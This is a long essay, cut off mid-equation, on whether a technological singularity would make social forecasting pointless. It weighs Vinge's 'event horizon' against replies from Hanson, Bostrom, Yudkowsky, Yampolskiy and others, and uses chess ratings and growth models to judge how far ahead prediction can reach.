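# Does a technological singularity make social forecasting pointless?

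## What is the singularity, and which version of it says that society cannot be foreseen?

A technological singularity is a supposed period in which technical progress becomes so fast, or so strange, that earlier ways of understanding history fail. In most versions, the cause is a superintelligence, meaning a mind or system of minds much more capable than any human in nearly every field. A Singularitarian is someone who expects a singularity and, in a narrower use of the word, also works to bring it about safely. Some people have said that if everything will soon change beyond recognition, trying to anticipate how work, families or governments will develop looks like wasted effort. Others answer that even very fast change has to pass through people, firms, states and conflicts, which can still be studied. Who is right depends partly on what "singularity" means, and people who use the word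 have never agreed on a definition.

### Where the idea came from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the term "singularity". In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named two forerunners. One was John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased a conversation with him about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

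The other forerunner was the statistician I. J. Good, who described a mechanism in 1965. If someone built a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. Human intelligence would then fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

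Vinge expected the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, whether through computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended. He called it a singularity because "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this early. They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future" that was quite near.

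The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His argument rests on a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that progress speeds up over time. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his estimate that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress. It also summarises the world he expects afterwards, in which there is no poverty, disease or want, and people find our society as remote as we find the Ice Age.

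These four claims use similar terms, but only Vinge's makes the limits of our knowledge part of the idea. Von Neumann's remark concerns a rupture in human affairs and leaves open whether anyone could see past it. Good describes a process. Kurzweil describes the world afterwards in optimistic detail, which he could hardly do if he thought it unknowable. The Long Now Foundation, in an account of the term, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking on the centre of a black hole, where the laws of science and our ability to predict would both break down. Vinge applied that picture to history. He later described a singularity more mildly, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is a weaker claim than that nobody can describe the future.

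### One word, several claims

Definitions have multiplied since. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* begins with an 1847 remark about a mechanical calculator. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI risk, notes that people have used the term inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers now rarely use it.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single point closely, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them one by one. The argument continued for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013)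 later republished eight of the comments. The exchange remains the best place to see defenders and critics of unpredictability answer each other directly. It is less useful as a sample of expert opinion, because many of the commentators were futurists and science-fiction writers. The economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian were invited, as was Good, but none of them sent comments.

In his comment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims covered by the word "singularity": that technological change becomes extremely fast, which he called Verticality; that superintelligence arrives; and that the world afterwards is unpredictable. He observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but that it was unclear which were part of the definition. If change became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could still foresee much of what followed, would that be a singularity?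 Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen, sorted the idea differently, and the novelist and critic Damien Broderick reported his scheme. In the sense he calls the Transcension, people turn themselves into something quite different by augmenting their bodies or moving their minds into computers. The Inflexion Point is the moment when the long S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and starts to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what goes on because it has become too weird. Broderick cautioned, though many later writers have missed it, that the Wall resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance and does not imply that anything as drastic lies behind it.

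Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Singularitarian writer on AI who had also commented in 1998, offers a third classification (Yudkowsky 2007). He describes three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. He places Kurzweil in the Accelerating Change school. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school, which he attributes to Vinge, is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky himself belong, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each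 improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits.

| Claim | Bostrom | Sandberg | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change becomes extremely fast | Verticality | Inflexion Point | Accelerating Change |
| Minds beyond the human appear | Superintelligence | Transcension | Intelligence Explosion |
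| Nobody can foresee what follows | Unpredictability | Wall, or Prediction Horizon | Event Horizon |

The table fits the schools only roughly. An intelligence explosion is also a claim about speed, for instance, and the Event Horizon school bases its conclusion on the arrival of greater minds. But the table helps show Yudkowsky's main point, which is that the core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of minds smarter than ours, is predicting something that is unpredictable under the strong Event Horizon claim. They are also ignoring the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, under which progress would depart from the old curve once such minds took over the work. The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims conflict too, because saying that intelligence will increase rapidly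 until it reaches physical limits is a prediction about the world beyond the horizon. Anyone who uses both Kurzweil's dates and Vinge's limit on prediction in the same argument therefore needs to explain where one stops applying and the other starts.

Very fast change and superintelligence are claims about what the world will be like, and neither alone determines what we can know about it. Fast change may be regular, and economists have models of growth that feeds on itself. Sandberg (2009) reviewed the models of a singularity then available and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that growth would probably become extremely rapid if people could copy minds as they copy software. These results are predictions about an economy during a singularity. Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would follow even if superintelligence arrived and change became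 extremely fast, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had included unpredictability in the definition of the singularity.

The unpredictability claim is the one that directly concerns social forecasting. It is a strong claim because, as Bostrom reads it, it says that knowledge about the world after a singularity is impossible to obtain, not just that we have little of it.

### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and social analysis

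People who try to anticipate social change do at least three things, and a town council planning its schools does all of them. It makes a forecast when it predicts that the number of pupils will fall by a tenth in five years. It makes a conditional forecast when it works out that the number would fall by a quarter if the town's largest employer closed, without claiming that the employer will close. It does social analysis when it studies how parents choose between schools, who turns up to oppose a closure, and how earlier closures changed the neighbourhood. Social analysis is the study of how people and institutions act, organise, conflict and adapt. Forecasting is one part of it, and much of the rest is still useful when the forecast is wrong.

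Writers on the future often run these together. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* cites, as an example of an extreme view, a paper on nanotechnology by Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who call predictability "irrelevant". Bostrom thinks it misguided to do without prediction altogether. But the passage he quotes is about preparation. Crow and Sarewitz want a foundation of knowledge on which to act, and they deny that this requires accurate prediction. They give up forecasts to keep social analysis. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* makes a similar division within a single event. After a terrorist outrage, we can be confident of anguished discussion on social media, but much less confident about what legislators will do.

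### The futility thesis, and who has held it

The futility thesis is the conclusion that trying to anticipate social change is pointless because a singularity is coming. It goes well beyond the unpredictability claim, which concerns only the world afterwards. To get from the one to the other, somebody has to show that nothing worth knowing lies on the near side of the wall, or that the wall is so close that the near side hardly matters, and also that conditional forecasts and social analysis fail along with plain forecasts. Four arguments offer support:

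- The greater-mind argument is that we cannot foresee a society shaped by minds far above our own, any more than a goldfish could foresee ours.
- The speed argument is that change will outrun any study of it, so that the forecast horizon, the distance ahead at which a forecast still beats a guess, shrinks towards nothing.
- According to the no-society argument, nothing will remain after a singularity that social science could describe.
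- The deferral argument is that we should leave social questions until a superintelligence can answer them or has made them irrelevant.

One of these arguments can fail while another holds. For example, the deferral argument would still hold if we could foresee a great deal, as long as something else could soon foresee it better.

Most reports of people who hold the thesis come from its opponents. In a 1998 comment, Hanson wrote that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking seriously past a certain point. He added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for attempting such analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Sandberg had complained that some discussions simply end with the remark that we cannot predict anything about the world after a singularity, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. The physicist Michael Nielsen named one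 form of the view the "Defeatist Hypothesis" in order to reject it. None of the three named anyone who had argued for the thesis.

Vinge is the obvious source for the claim that society cannot be foreseen past the singularity, though only some of his statements support it. In 1995 he told *Wired* magazine that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", according to Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet. Three years later, replying to a dozen critics, he was more careful. He said superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and called this mild form of the claim very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he had no decisive argument for it and found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the email list, was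 mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable".

Vinge never concluded that social forecasting was pointless. In his 1993 essay he forecast social changes before the singularity, including the automation of ever higher-level jobs and, eventually, true technological unemployment. In the 1998 exchange he recommended scenarios, which are conditional forecasts, as a guide to symptoms to watch for and to the safest strategies. He told Hanson that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition came slowly it was "a matter of life and death that we do so". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he favoured enhancing human intelligence, partly because researchers might then keep up with events and exercise some thoughtful control over them.

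Yudkowsky came closer in a 1998 comment, where he made the no-society argument himself. He called it a common mistake to ask how the Singularity would alter our world, predicted that our society would "evaporate", and answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question. By 2007, however, he was treating absolute unpredictability as a strong claim made by one school among several.

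There are also shorter first-hand statements, mostly in minor sources. Vatsa (2026), in *The Singularity Paradox*, writes that any forecast about the singularity is wrong, because the world it describes will exceed the intelligence that made the forecast. System Override's blog post *Singularity* argues from speed instead, concluding that our ability to anticipate the next "societal shift" becomes obsolete. RedShark News' trade-press article *Technological event horizon* says the future will pass a threshold beyond which its shape cannot be predicted, and describes that threshold as worryingly close. These pieces assert their premises but do not explain why conditional forecasts or social analysis should also fail. Other writers present the case but then limit or reject it. In a post from the open discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney sets out the analogy that makes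 the analysis of posthumans look "hopeless" and then argues against it. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis* gives an argument for unpredictability but adds that it does not rule out all predictions.

So people attribute the futility thesis to others more often than they defend it. Bostrom's comment suggests one reason why committed Singularitarians would hesitate to defend it. If nothing could be known about the world after a singularity, nobody could predict how present actions would affect it, and nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well.

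## Can we know anything about a society shaped by minds greater than ours?

The greater-mind argument began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whom experimenters raise to human intelligence. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human being to get similar treatment. When he once tried something like it, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either. Vinge decided that he had run into a general limit. Although an author can describe a spaceship he could not build, he can hardly write out the thoughts of a character much cleverer than he is, and if such characters are going to run the world, he cannot describe that world either. The "opaque wall" in Vinge's 1993 essay is the same difficulty applied to forecasting.

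As an argument about society, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will create, or become, minds as far above ours as ours are above the minds of animals.
2. Those minds will shape the society that comes after.
3. No mind can understand or predict minds so far above it.
4. Nobody can foresee a society without understanding or predicting the minds that shape it.
5. We therefore cannot foresee the society that comes after.

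Most of Vinge's critics were willing to suppose that minds greater than ours might one day exist. Some argued that a lesser mind can understand something of a greater one. Others said that we can foresee a good deal about a society without understanding the minds in charge of it.

### The goldfish

Vinge supports the argument mainly by analogy. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview for *Wired*, he said that the closest parallel to the arrival of superhuman machines was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. He told the science-fiction magazine *Lightspeed* that new inventions had always had unexpected consequences, but that people could understand those consequences once they came. In his example, Mark Twain, brought to the twenty-first century by a time machine, would catch up in a day or two, but no explanation would help a goldfish do the same.

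Twain could follow an explanation of our world, but that does not mean he could have foreseen it. A goldfish can do neither. Forecasters are worse off than Twain on his visit, because nobody comes back from the future to explain it. So even if we are more like Twain than the goldfish, our forecasts of a posthuman society could still be poor. But their failure would be a matter of degree, whereas the unpredictability claim says it is absolute.

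In *Technological Singularity*, an annotated reprint of his 1993 essay, Vinge (2013) gives reasons to think we might not understand a society shaped by superhuman minds. He distinguishes weakly superhuman minds, which are human-equivalent but faster, from strongly superhuman ones, which differ in more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run on a fast computer, would add up to any human insight. He expects strongly superhuman minds to exchange information so quickly that they can copy and merge pieces of an ego, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He thinks our ideas of good and evil would not fit this new era because they assume separate, unchanging minds joined by slow links such as speech.

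Vinge's account of how odd posthumans might be is itself a set of claims about life after the singularity. He reached them by reasoning from what computers and networks can do to what minds made of them could do. He even expects certain notions of ethics to carry over, and suggests that such minds might distinguish themselves from others by how much information passes between them. Hanson pointed out in his 1998 comment that Vinge had discovered this oddness by applying the concepts of mind we already have, which is hard to reconcile with those concepts being useless after the singularity.

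### Incomprehensible by definition

Another version of the argument makes incomprehensibility part of the definition of a posthuman, and doesn't involve animals. It appeared on the Extropians email list in July 1998, a few weeks before the organised discussion of Vinge. A contributor listed in the archive as Eugene L. had written about posthuman "gods" who would have no banking and whom we could not comprehend. Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, asked how he could be sure of this, and whether it was true by definition. Eugene L. admitted that he could not be sure, but said that incomprehensibility was part of the definition. He said that if he could predict what a posthuman would do, it would be no different from a wind-up toy.

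Hanson replied that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Everybody we know falls in that region. You may be fairly sure how an old friend will vote but have no idea what she will say next. He also asked why, given the definition, anyone should believe gods will ever exist.

I take that second question to be the more damaging, since definitions do not bring anything into existence.

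The argument that we cannot know anything about a posthuman society works only if "posthuman" changes meaning partway through. If the word means a being we cannot comprehend, then a machine that outdoes every living engineer but whose aims we know well is not posthuman, and somebody has to show separately that incomprehensible beings will follow. If it only means a being much cleverer than we are, then whether we could comprehend it is still in dispute.

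In the same message, Hanson set out what a defender of the wall would have to prove. Predicting at time A what will happen at a later time B gets harder as the gap between them grows, whatever the dates. The defender must also show that there is a special time S between A and B, and that predictions reaching past S face an extra difficulty beyond the one that comes from distance. Eugene L. had said that the range of possible developments "suddenly explodes" there. Hanson wanted to know why it should, and complained that people kept reminding him that prediction is hard in general.

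### Is understanding a ladder?

Hanson answered the goldfish comparison more fully in his invited comment on Vinge. He thought it treated intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another much higher up, and that the sciences of mind had given us a richer picture. Theories of language, logic and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, from far more restricted ones. Goldfish are among the restricted ones. They fail to understand us because they seem unable to understand anything in the abstract, so we can infer little from their failure about how a creature with general language would fare. Hanson argued that once a mind can think abstractly, how well it understands other minds depends mostly on how much it knows about minds in general.

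He allowed that the best account of the most competitive new minds might need concepts nobody has yet. But he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop those concepts or have them explained to us. As an example, he pointed to how much people had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious work.

One objection is that the new minds may be too complicated for any one person to understand. Hanson replied that even if individuals have such a limit, humanity as a whole does not, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. Damien Sullivan took this further in the open discussion that followed. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he said that a chief executive's decisions rest on more information processing than any single mind could carry out. In his view, companies are already superhuman in this respect, yet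 economists and sociologists still study them.

This reply is a strong argument against the claim that we could understand nothing, but a much weaker reason to expect useful forecasts. When Vinge restated it, he added that a human-level mind might grasp higher levels only slowly. An account of posthuman politics that takes scholars a century to work out is no help to someone who has ten years. Being able to describe any society in our language also doesn't tell us which of the many describable societies we will get. Hanson himself allowed for this uncertainty. He denied that there was a sharp horizon and said that our vision fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", which new kinds of mind might thicken somewhat. He later wrote a book describing one possible society, made up of emulated human brains.

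Finney (1998) granted that posthumans might stand to us as we stand to insects, and asked what would follow. Insects probably do not understand anything in our sense of the word, so their failure to understand us proves little. For a fairer comparison, he considered the rough model of the world that evolution has built into insects' behaviour, which does a similar job to understanding. A butterfly, for example, finds flowers and keeps away from large animals. Finney thought this model works reasonably well on human beings for the things it covers. Some people who come near butterflies do want to catch them, so avoiding people makes sense, and ants, fleas and roaches have thrived in our company for a very long time. By analogy, we might predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

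Finney's example also shows how little such predictions may be worth. An ant colony can cope with how humans usually behave, but its model doesn't cover a new pesticide or a decision to pave the field, and those decide whether the colony survives. The insects around us are also the ones whose models happened to work. Finney has shown that it is too strong to say we can know "nothing at all", but not that we could foresee the parts of a posthuman society that would matter most to us.

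### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom asked what we could predict about posthumans even if we could not imagine being one. He thought superintelligence would set off space colonisation, spreading as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This conflicted with Vinge's suggestion to Kelly that we meet no aliens because advanced civilisations become too weird to interact with. Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable, although he suspected there might not be several.

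Bostrom's most ambitious proposal for prediction, the track hypothesis, starts from the fact that people will create the first superintelligence, or turn into it, so they should be able to influence its values. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they intended, and it will keep them. Bostrom rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent mind will revolt and adopt a worthier cause, which he thought was at most a fact about human psychology. A superintelligence could want nothing except as many park benches as possible, though it is hard to see why anyone would build one like that.

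Bostrom next argues that a superintelligence will have technology advanced enough to make the world conform to its values, so those values will determine what the world becomes. He suggests listing the values that many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold around the time somebody builds one. Each value on the list defines an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. The world will probably end up in one of these states. Bostrom calls the routes to them tracks, because once events start along one, they will continue to its end.

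If this is right, then anyone who wants to forecast society after the singularity should study what influential people want before it and which of them are likely to prevail. That is ordinary social analysis, and the greater-mind argument gives no reason to think it impossible.

But the list is short only if nobody makes the serious mistake of letting a superintelligence acquire its values by accident. Such a system could have goals that no influential person ever had, and far more goals could arise by accident than people would plausibly intend. Forecasting is difficult even without such an accident. Yampolskiy (2019) observes in *Unpredictability of AI* that in most real cases people may know a system's overall goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". We could not predict a society's laws from that goal, since two governments could share it and still disagree about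 every law.

Bostrom himself acknowledged further limits. Even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to work out what physical arrangement of the universe would contain the most. We might also be unable to imagine what living in it would feel like, and in that sense he accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He did not mention that the hypothesis concerns where the world ends up, whereas people who plan for social change mostly care about the years in between. The hypothesis also fits best if there is a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-maker has final control. If several superintelligences with different values have to bargain, the world may end up in a state that none of them would have chosen.

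### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess is a cleaner case of a lesser mind predicting a greater one. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not tell which move it would make next. If they could have, they could have played as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. But they knew it would try to win. Writers on AI safety call this combination Vingean uncertainty. Yampolskiy quotes the reference site Arbital, which defines it as becoming less sure of a very intelligent program's exact actions and more sure of the final outcome.

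You can know the result of a game better than the moves that produce it. Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, in every position, give each of its legal moves a probability. A second program picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, you give both programs' moves the same probabilities, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. A surprising move from the random program is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue probably exploits something you missed. You know that Deep Blue is built to reach checkmate and is good at it, but your probabilities for single moves don't include that knowledge.

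The Elo rating system, with which chess organisations rank players, puts numbers on this. Count a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

For equal players, D is 0, the power of ten is 1, and E is one half. A gap of 400 points makes the power one tenth, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points makes it one hundredth, so E is about 0.99. In a hundred-game match, a player can therefore expect about fifty points against an equal, nine against an opponent 400 points stronger, and one against an opponent 800 points stronger. The formula uses no information about moves, and as the gap widens, the weaker player can predict the score more easily even though the stronger player's moves become harder to guess.

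Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same idea to superintelligence in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they answer that it is impossible in some respects but not all. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a recent chess program, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They think the same holds for AIs that steer the real world. The smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. This is a conditional forecast that does not specify the destination.

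### What Yampolskiy proves

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues harder for unpredictability than the other sources here. He defines it narrowly, as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

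The proof has a gap, because people can predict decisions they could not have made themselves. A patient with no surgical training may know exactly what her surgeon will do next because the surgeon has told her. The proof works better against someone who tries to reach the same decisions by reasoning alone, but even then it rules out only predictions that are exact and always right. Yampolskiy concedes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and he concludes that we can make AI safer but never perfectly safe.

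He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes can be predicted in coarse terms even though there is no shortcut to their full detail. Most social forecasts are coarse in this way. Demographers can estimate how many couples will marry next year without knowing which ones, because there are so many couples that the surprises largely cancel out. Under a singleton, one decision-maker's surprising choice would be the whole society's choice, with no others to offset it. Coarse description may therefore fail to make such a society predictable, even if it helps with a society of many minds.

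### Where the chess analogy stops

Chess players know what counts as winning, but a society's goals are a large part of what we want to find out. Even if we know that a superintelligence will get what it wants, we can't predict anything about schools, wages or courts without knowing what that is. Chess also has only two players, and whatever one wins the other loses. Two powers in a society can both gain from trade or both lose from a war, so asking who will win may be the wrong question.

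The number of powerful agents matters too. If one mind far outclasses every other, we should expect it to prevail, as in the chess analogy. If there are many minds of about the same strength, D is near zero and E is near one half, so the formula doesn't predict a winner. Bostrom's appeal to economic rationality might help there, since competition limits what each mind can do. A forecaster would need to know which case to expect before choosing a method. Which case arises depends on who builds the machines and whether others can catch up.

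People often change the laws of their societies, whereas Deep Blue had to play by the fixed rules of chess. A clever agent in a society may do better by changing a rule than by playing well under it. Arbital's contributors, whom Yampolskiy also quotes on this, contrast domains that we know well with domains that we know only in part. We know chemistry well, and they think that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. Human psychology is complicated and full of unknown pathways, and people have often been surprised by the ways others found to exploit it, so we should expect strategies there that we would not recognise in advance. Social forecasting faces the same problem because societies are made up of people.

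Finally, a chess rating summarises past games, and Stockfish has a long record against known opponents. Superintelligences have no comparable record of running a society, so confidence that they would reach their goals has to come from theory.

Some knowledge avoids all these problems because it concerns what no agent can do. In his 1998 comment, Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures, which requires no insight into anybody's goals. Vinge had suggested that any measurable goal a human could state would be attainable after a singularity, but he granted that Nielsen's examples showed some clear goals to be out of reach.

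### What Vinge gave up

By the end of the 1998 exchange, Vinge had fallen back on the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". This claim attracted him because he had begun to imagine a superhuman whose self-aware part was not much deeper than a human's. In his replies, he pointed out that we are conscious of only a small part of what goes on in our heads and depend on the rest for things like creativity. A superhuman might be similar, with a vast amount of information processing underneath and an agent at the top that made decisions based on what came up. It would be a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. We might understand the agent's aims and how it makes decisions, and still have no idea what its intuition would suggest next.

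Vinge attached a 1996 essay in which he did some forecasting of his own. He wrote that the posthuman world is in a sense "beyond human knowing", then looked for hints about it in bacteria and business corporations. He introduced the result as one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding a "[sic]" and a smiley. Bacteria swap genetic material across a very wide range of types, so even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. Companies grow, split and merge, and a failed firm's knowledge often carries on elsewhere. Vinge imagined a network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which would join to work on an extremely complex problem and then break up into smaller souls. Competition among them would be more like sharing than a fight to the death.

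In 1998 Vinge stopped claiming that he could prove his intuition about the event horizon, but he kept the intuition, so it would be wrong to call the exchange a recantation. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death, he said that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, and repeated his goldfish analogy. In a later interview with Education Futures, *The Singularity and Schools*, he said he was still where he had been in 1993 and spoke of "vast and unknowable change".

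He added one qualification in 2008, telling Orban that if people became smarter along the way, it might not matter that we cannot understand greater minds now. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him much the same in 1982. Moravec declined to use the word "singularity" because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to find the journey quite clear. This is good news for people who become smarter, but it helps today's forecasters less, because they have to make their predictions with the minds they have now.

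Vinge thought the usefulness of speculation depended on the speed of the transition. In his annotated essay, he describes a hard takeoff as one that takes a few hundred hours, and thinks it would be very hard to plan for. A soft takeoff would take decades, perhaps more than a century, and seemed to him much more open to planning and careful experiment. He had called thinking about superhumans a matter of life and death in this slower case, though he warned that we might not know which way to push.

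The greater-mind argument limits how detailed our forecasts can be, but it does not rule them out. Nobody today can list the occupations in a society run by superintelligences, and someone who tried would be like an author inventing the thoughts of a cleverer character. But we can say something about whether people will still earn wages. If many superintelligences compete, care only about cost, and would pay more to employ a person than the work is worth, they will not employ people. People without property will then have to live on gifts or on whatever the law obliges someone to pay them. We need to understand very little about greater minds to make this conditional forecast. We cannot infer from it whether its conditions will hold, and the greater-mind argument gives us reason to be modest about that.

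Hanson thought Vinge's restatement of his view left little to dispute about whether we could understand such a society. Most thoughtful people, Hanson wrote, would agree that we can hardly picture what our descendants will be like if they keep improving their technology for another billion years. He thought Vinge's view differed essentially in timing, since Vinge made the radical claim that a change of that size would probably take only a few years and would begin within decades.

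## How much does faster change shorten the view ahead?

The speed argument can be made even if people remain the most intelligent beings on earth, as long as their technology improves faster every year. A sociologist might spend two years studying how offices use a piece of software, only for the offices to replace it before she publishes. If the pace keeps rising, studies of schools, marriages and governments could also be out of date before publication, and nobody would have a reason to begin one.

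Faster change makes social forecasting futile when a finding stays useful for less time than people need to produce it and act on it. People who argue that change is too fast to forecast rarely estimate either length of time. They also tend to say "faster and faster" about two kinds of growth that affect forecasting very differently.

### Two kinds of fast growth

A simple model illustrates the difference, though it is not an empirical law. Suppose an analysis stays useful until technology has improved by a factor F, on whatever measure you prefer. The forecast horizon, h, is the time this improvement takes.

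Under exponential growth, technology doubles at a fixed interval, d. After a time h it has multiplied by 2^(h/d), and setting this equal to F gives

h = d × log2(F)

If F is 8, the analysis stays valid for three doublings. If technology doubles every four months, that is 12 months. This is short enough to ruin many research projects, but an analysis made next year, or in fifty years, will also last 12 months.

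Under hyperbolic growth, the level of technology is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present and T is a fixed date at which the formula becomes infinite. After a time h, technology has grown by a factor of (T − t)/(T − t − h). Setting this equal to F gives

h = (T − t)(1 − 1/F)

If F is 8, an analysis lasts for seven-eighths of the time remaining until T. An analysis made ten years before T therefore lasts 8.75 years. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter.

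| Time left before T | Horizon, hyperbolic growth | Horizon, exponential growth (d = 4 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.75 years | 12 months |
| 2 years | 21 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 10.5 months | 12 months |
| 1 month | about 27 days | 12 months |

For most of the decade before T, the world heading for a singularity is easier to forecast than the one growing exponentially. Its horizon drops below 12 months only about fourteen months before T. But better analysis extends its horizon proportionally much less. Raising F from 8 to 64 doubles the horizon under exponential growth, from 12 months to 24. Under hyperbolic growth, ten years before T, it adds about one year, and no value of F carries an analysis past T. Hanson had asked defenders of the wall to show that prediction faces an extra difficulty beyond some special date. T is such a date under hyperbolic growth, but exponential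 growth has none, however fast it is.

Growth can lead to a final date, by which infinitely many doublings would have occurred, only if its doubling time keeps shrinking fast enough. If successive doublings took five years, two and a half, one and a quarter and so on, they would add up to ten years. But if they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total would eventually exceed any number, so the forecasting horizon would keep shrinking but there would be no final date.

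The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that most writers who model an intelligence explosion choose hyperbolic growth because exponential growth is often too slow for the explosion they envision. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. An analysis that remained valid until intelligence had grown a thousandfold would therefore be useful for nearly all of those 18 months, but not after that.

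But nothing people build becomes infinite, so growth has to leave a hyperbolic curve before T, and the formula fails when it does. The horizon stops shrinking once the doubling time does. If doubling time levelled off at a month, an analysis with F equal to 8 would last three doublings, or three months.

Seeing three months ahead is no better than seeing nothing for a national survey that takes two years, but the time needed for a study can also change. Carrigan's *Accelerating into the singularity* quotes at length from a book on the singularity by Murray Shanahan, who imagines a society of AIs in a simulated world that runs ten times faster than ours. Three months by our clocks would be two and a half years by theirs, long enough for the survey. That would help us only if such researchers worked for us and people could act on the results in time.

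The model also uses a single number for F, but findings go out of date at different rates. An estimate of how many programmers a bank will hire may be out of date after one doubling of what software can do, while an account of why siblings quarrel over a parent's house may still hold after many doublings. The speed argument is therefore much stronger against some kinds of social analysis than others.

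### The Friday when population became infinite

Scientists have already used hyperbolic growth to set an exact date beyond which a trend can't be projected. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that growth per head falls as a population gets larger, because crowded animals compete for food. That assumption fits fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people are different because they communicate. They form coalitions, and in the end humanity behaves like one player in a game against nature, a player that gets better as it gets larger. The authors therefore made growth per head rise with the population, N:

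dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

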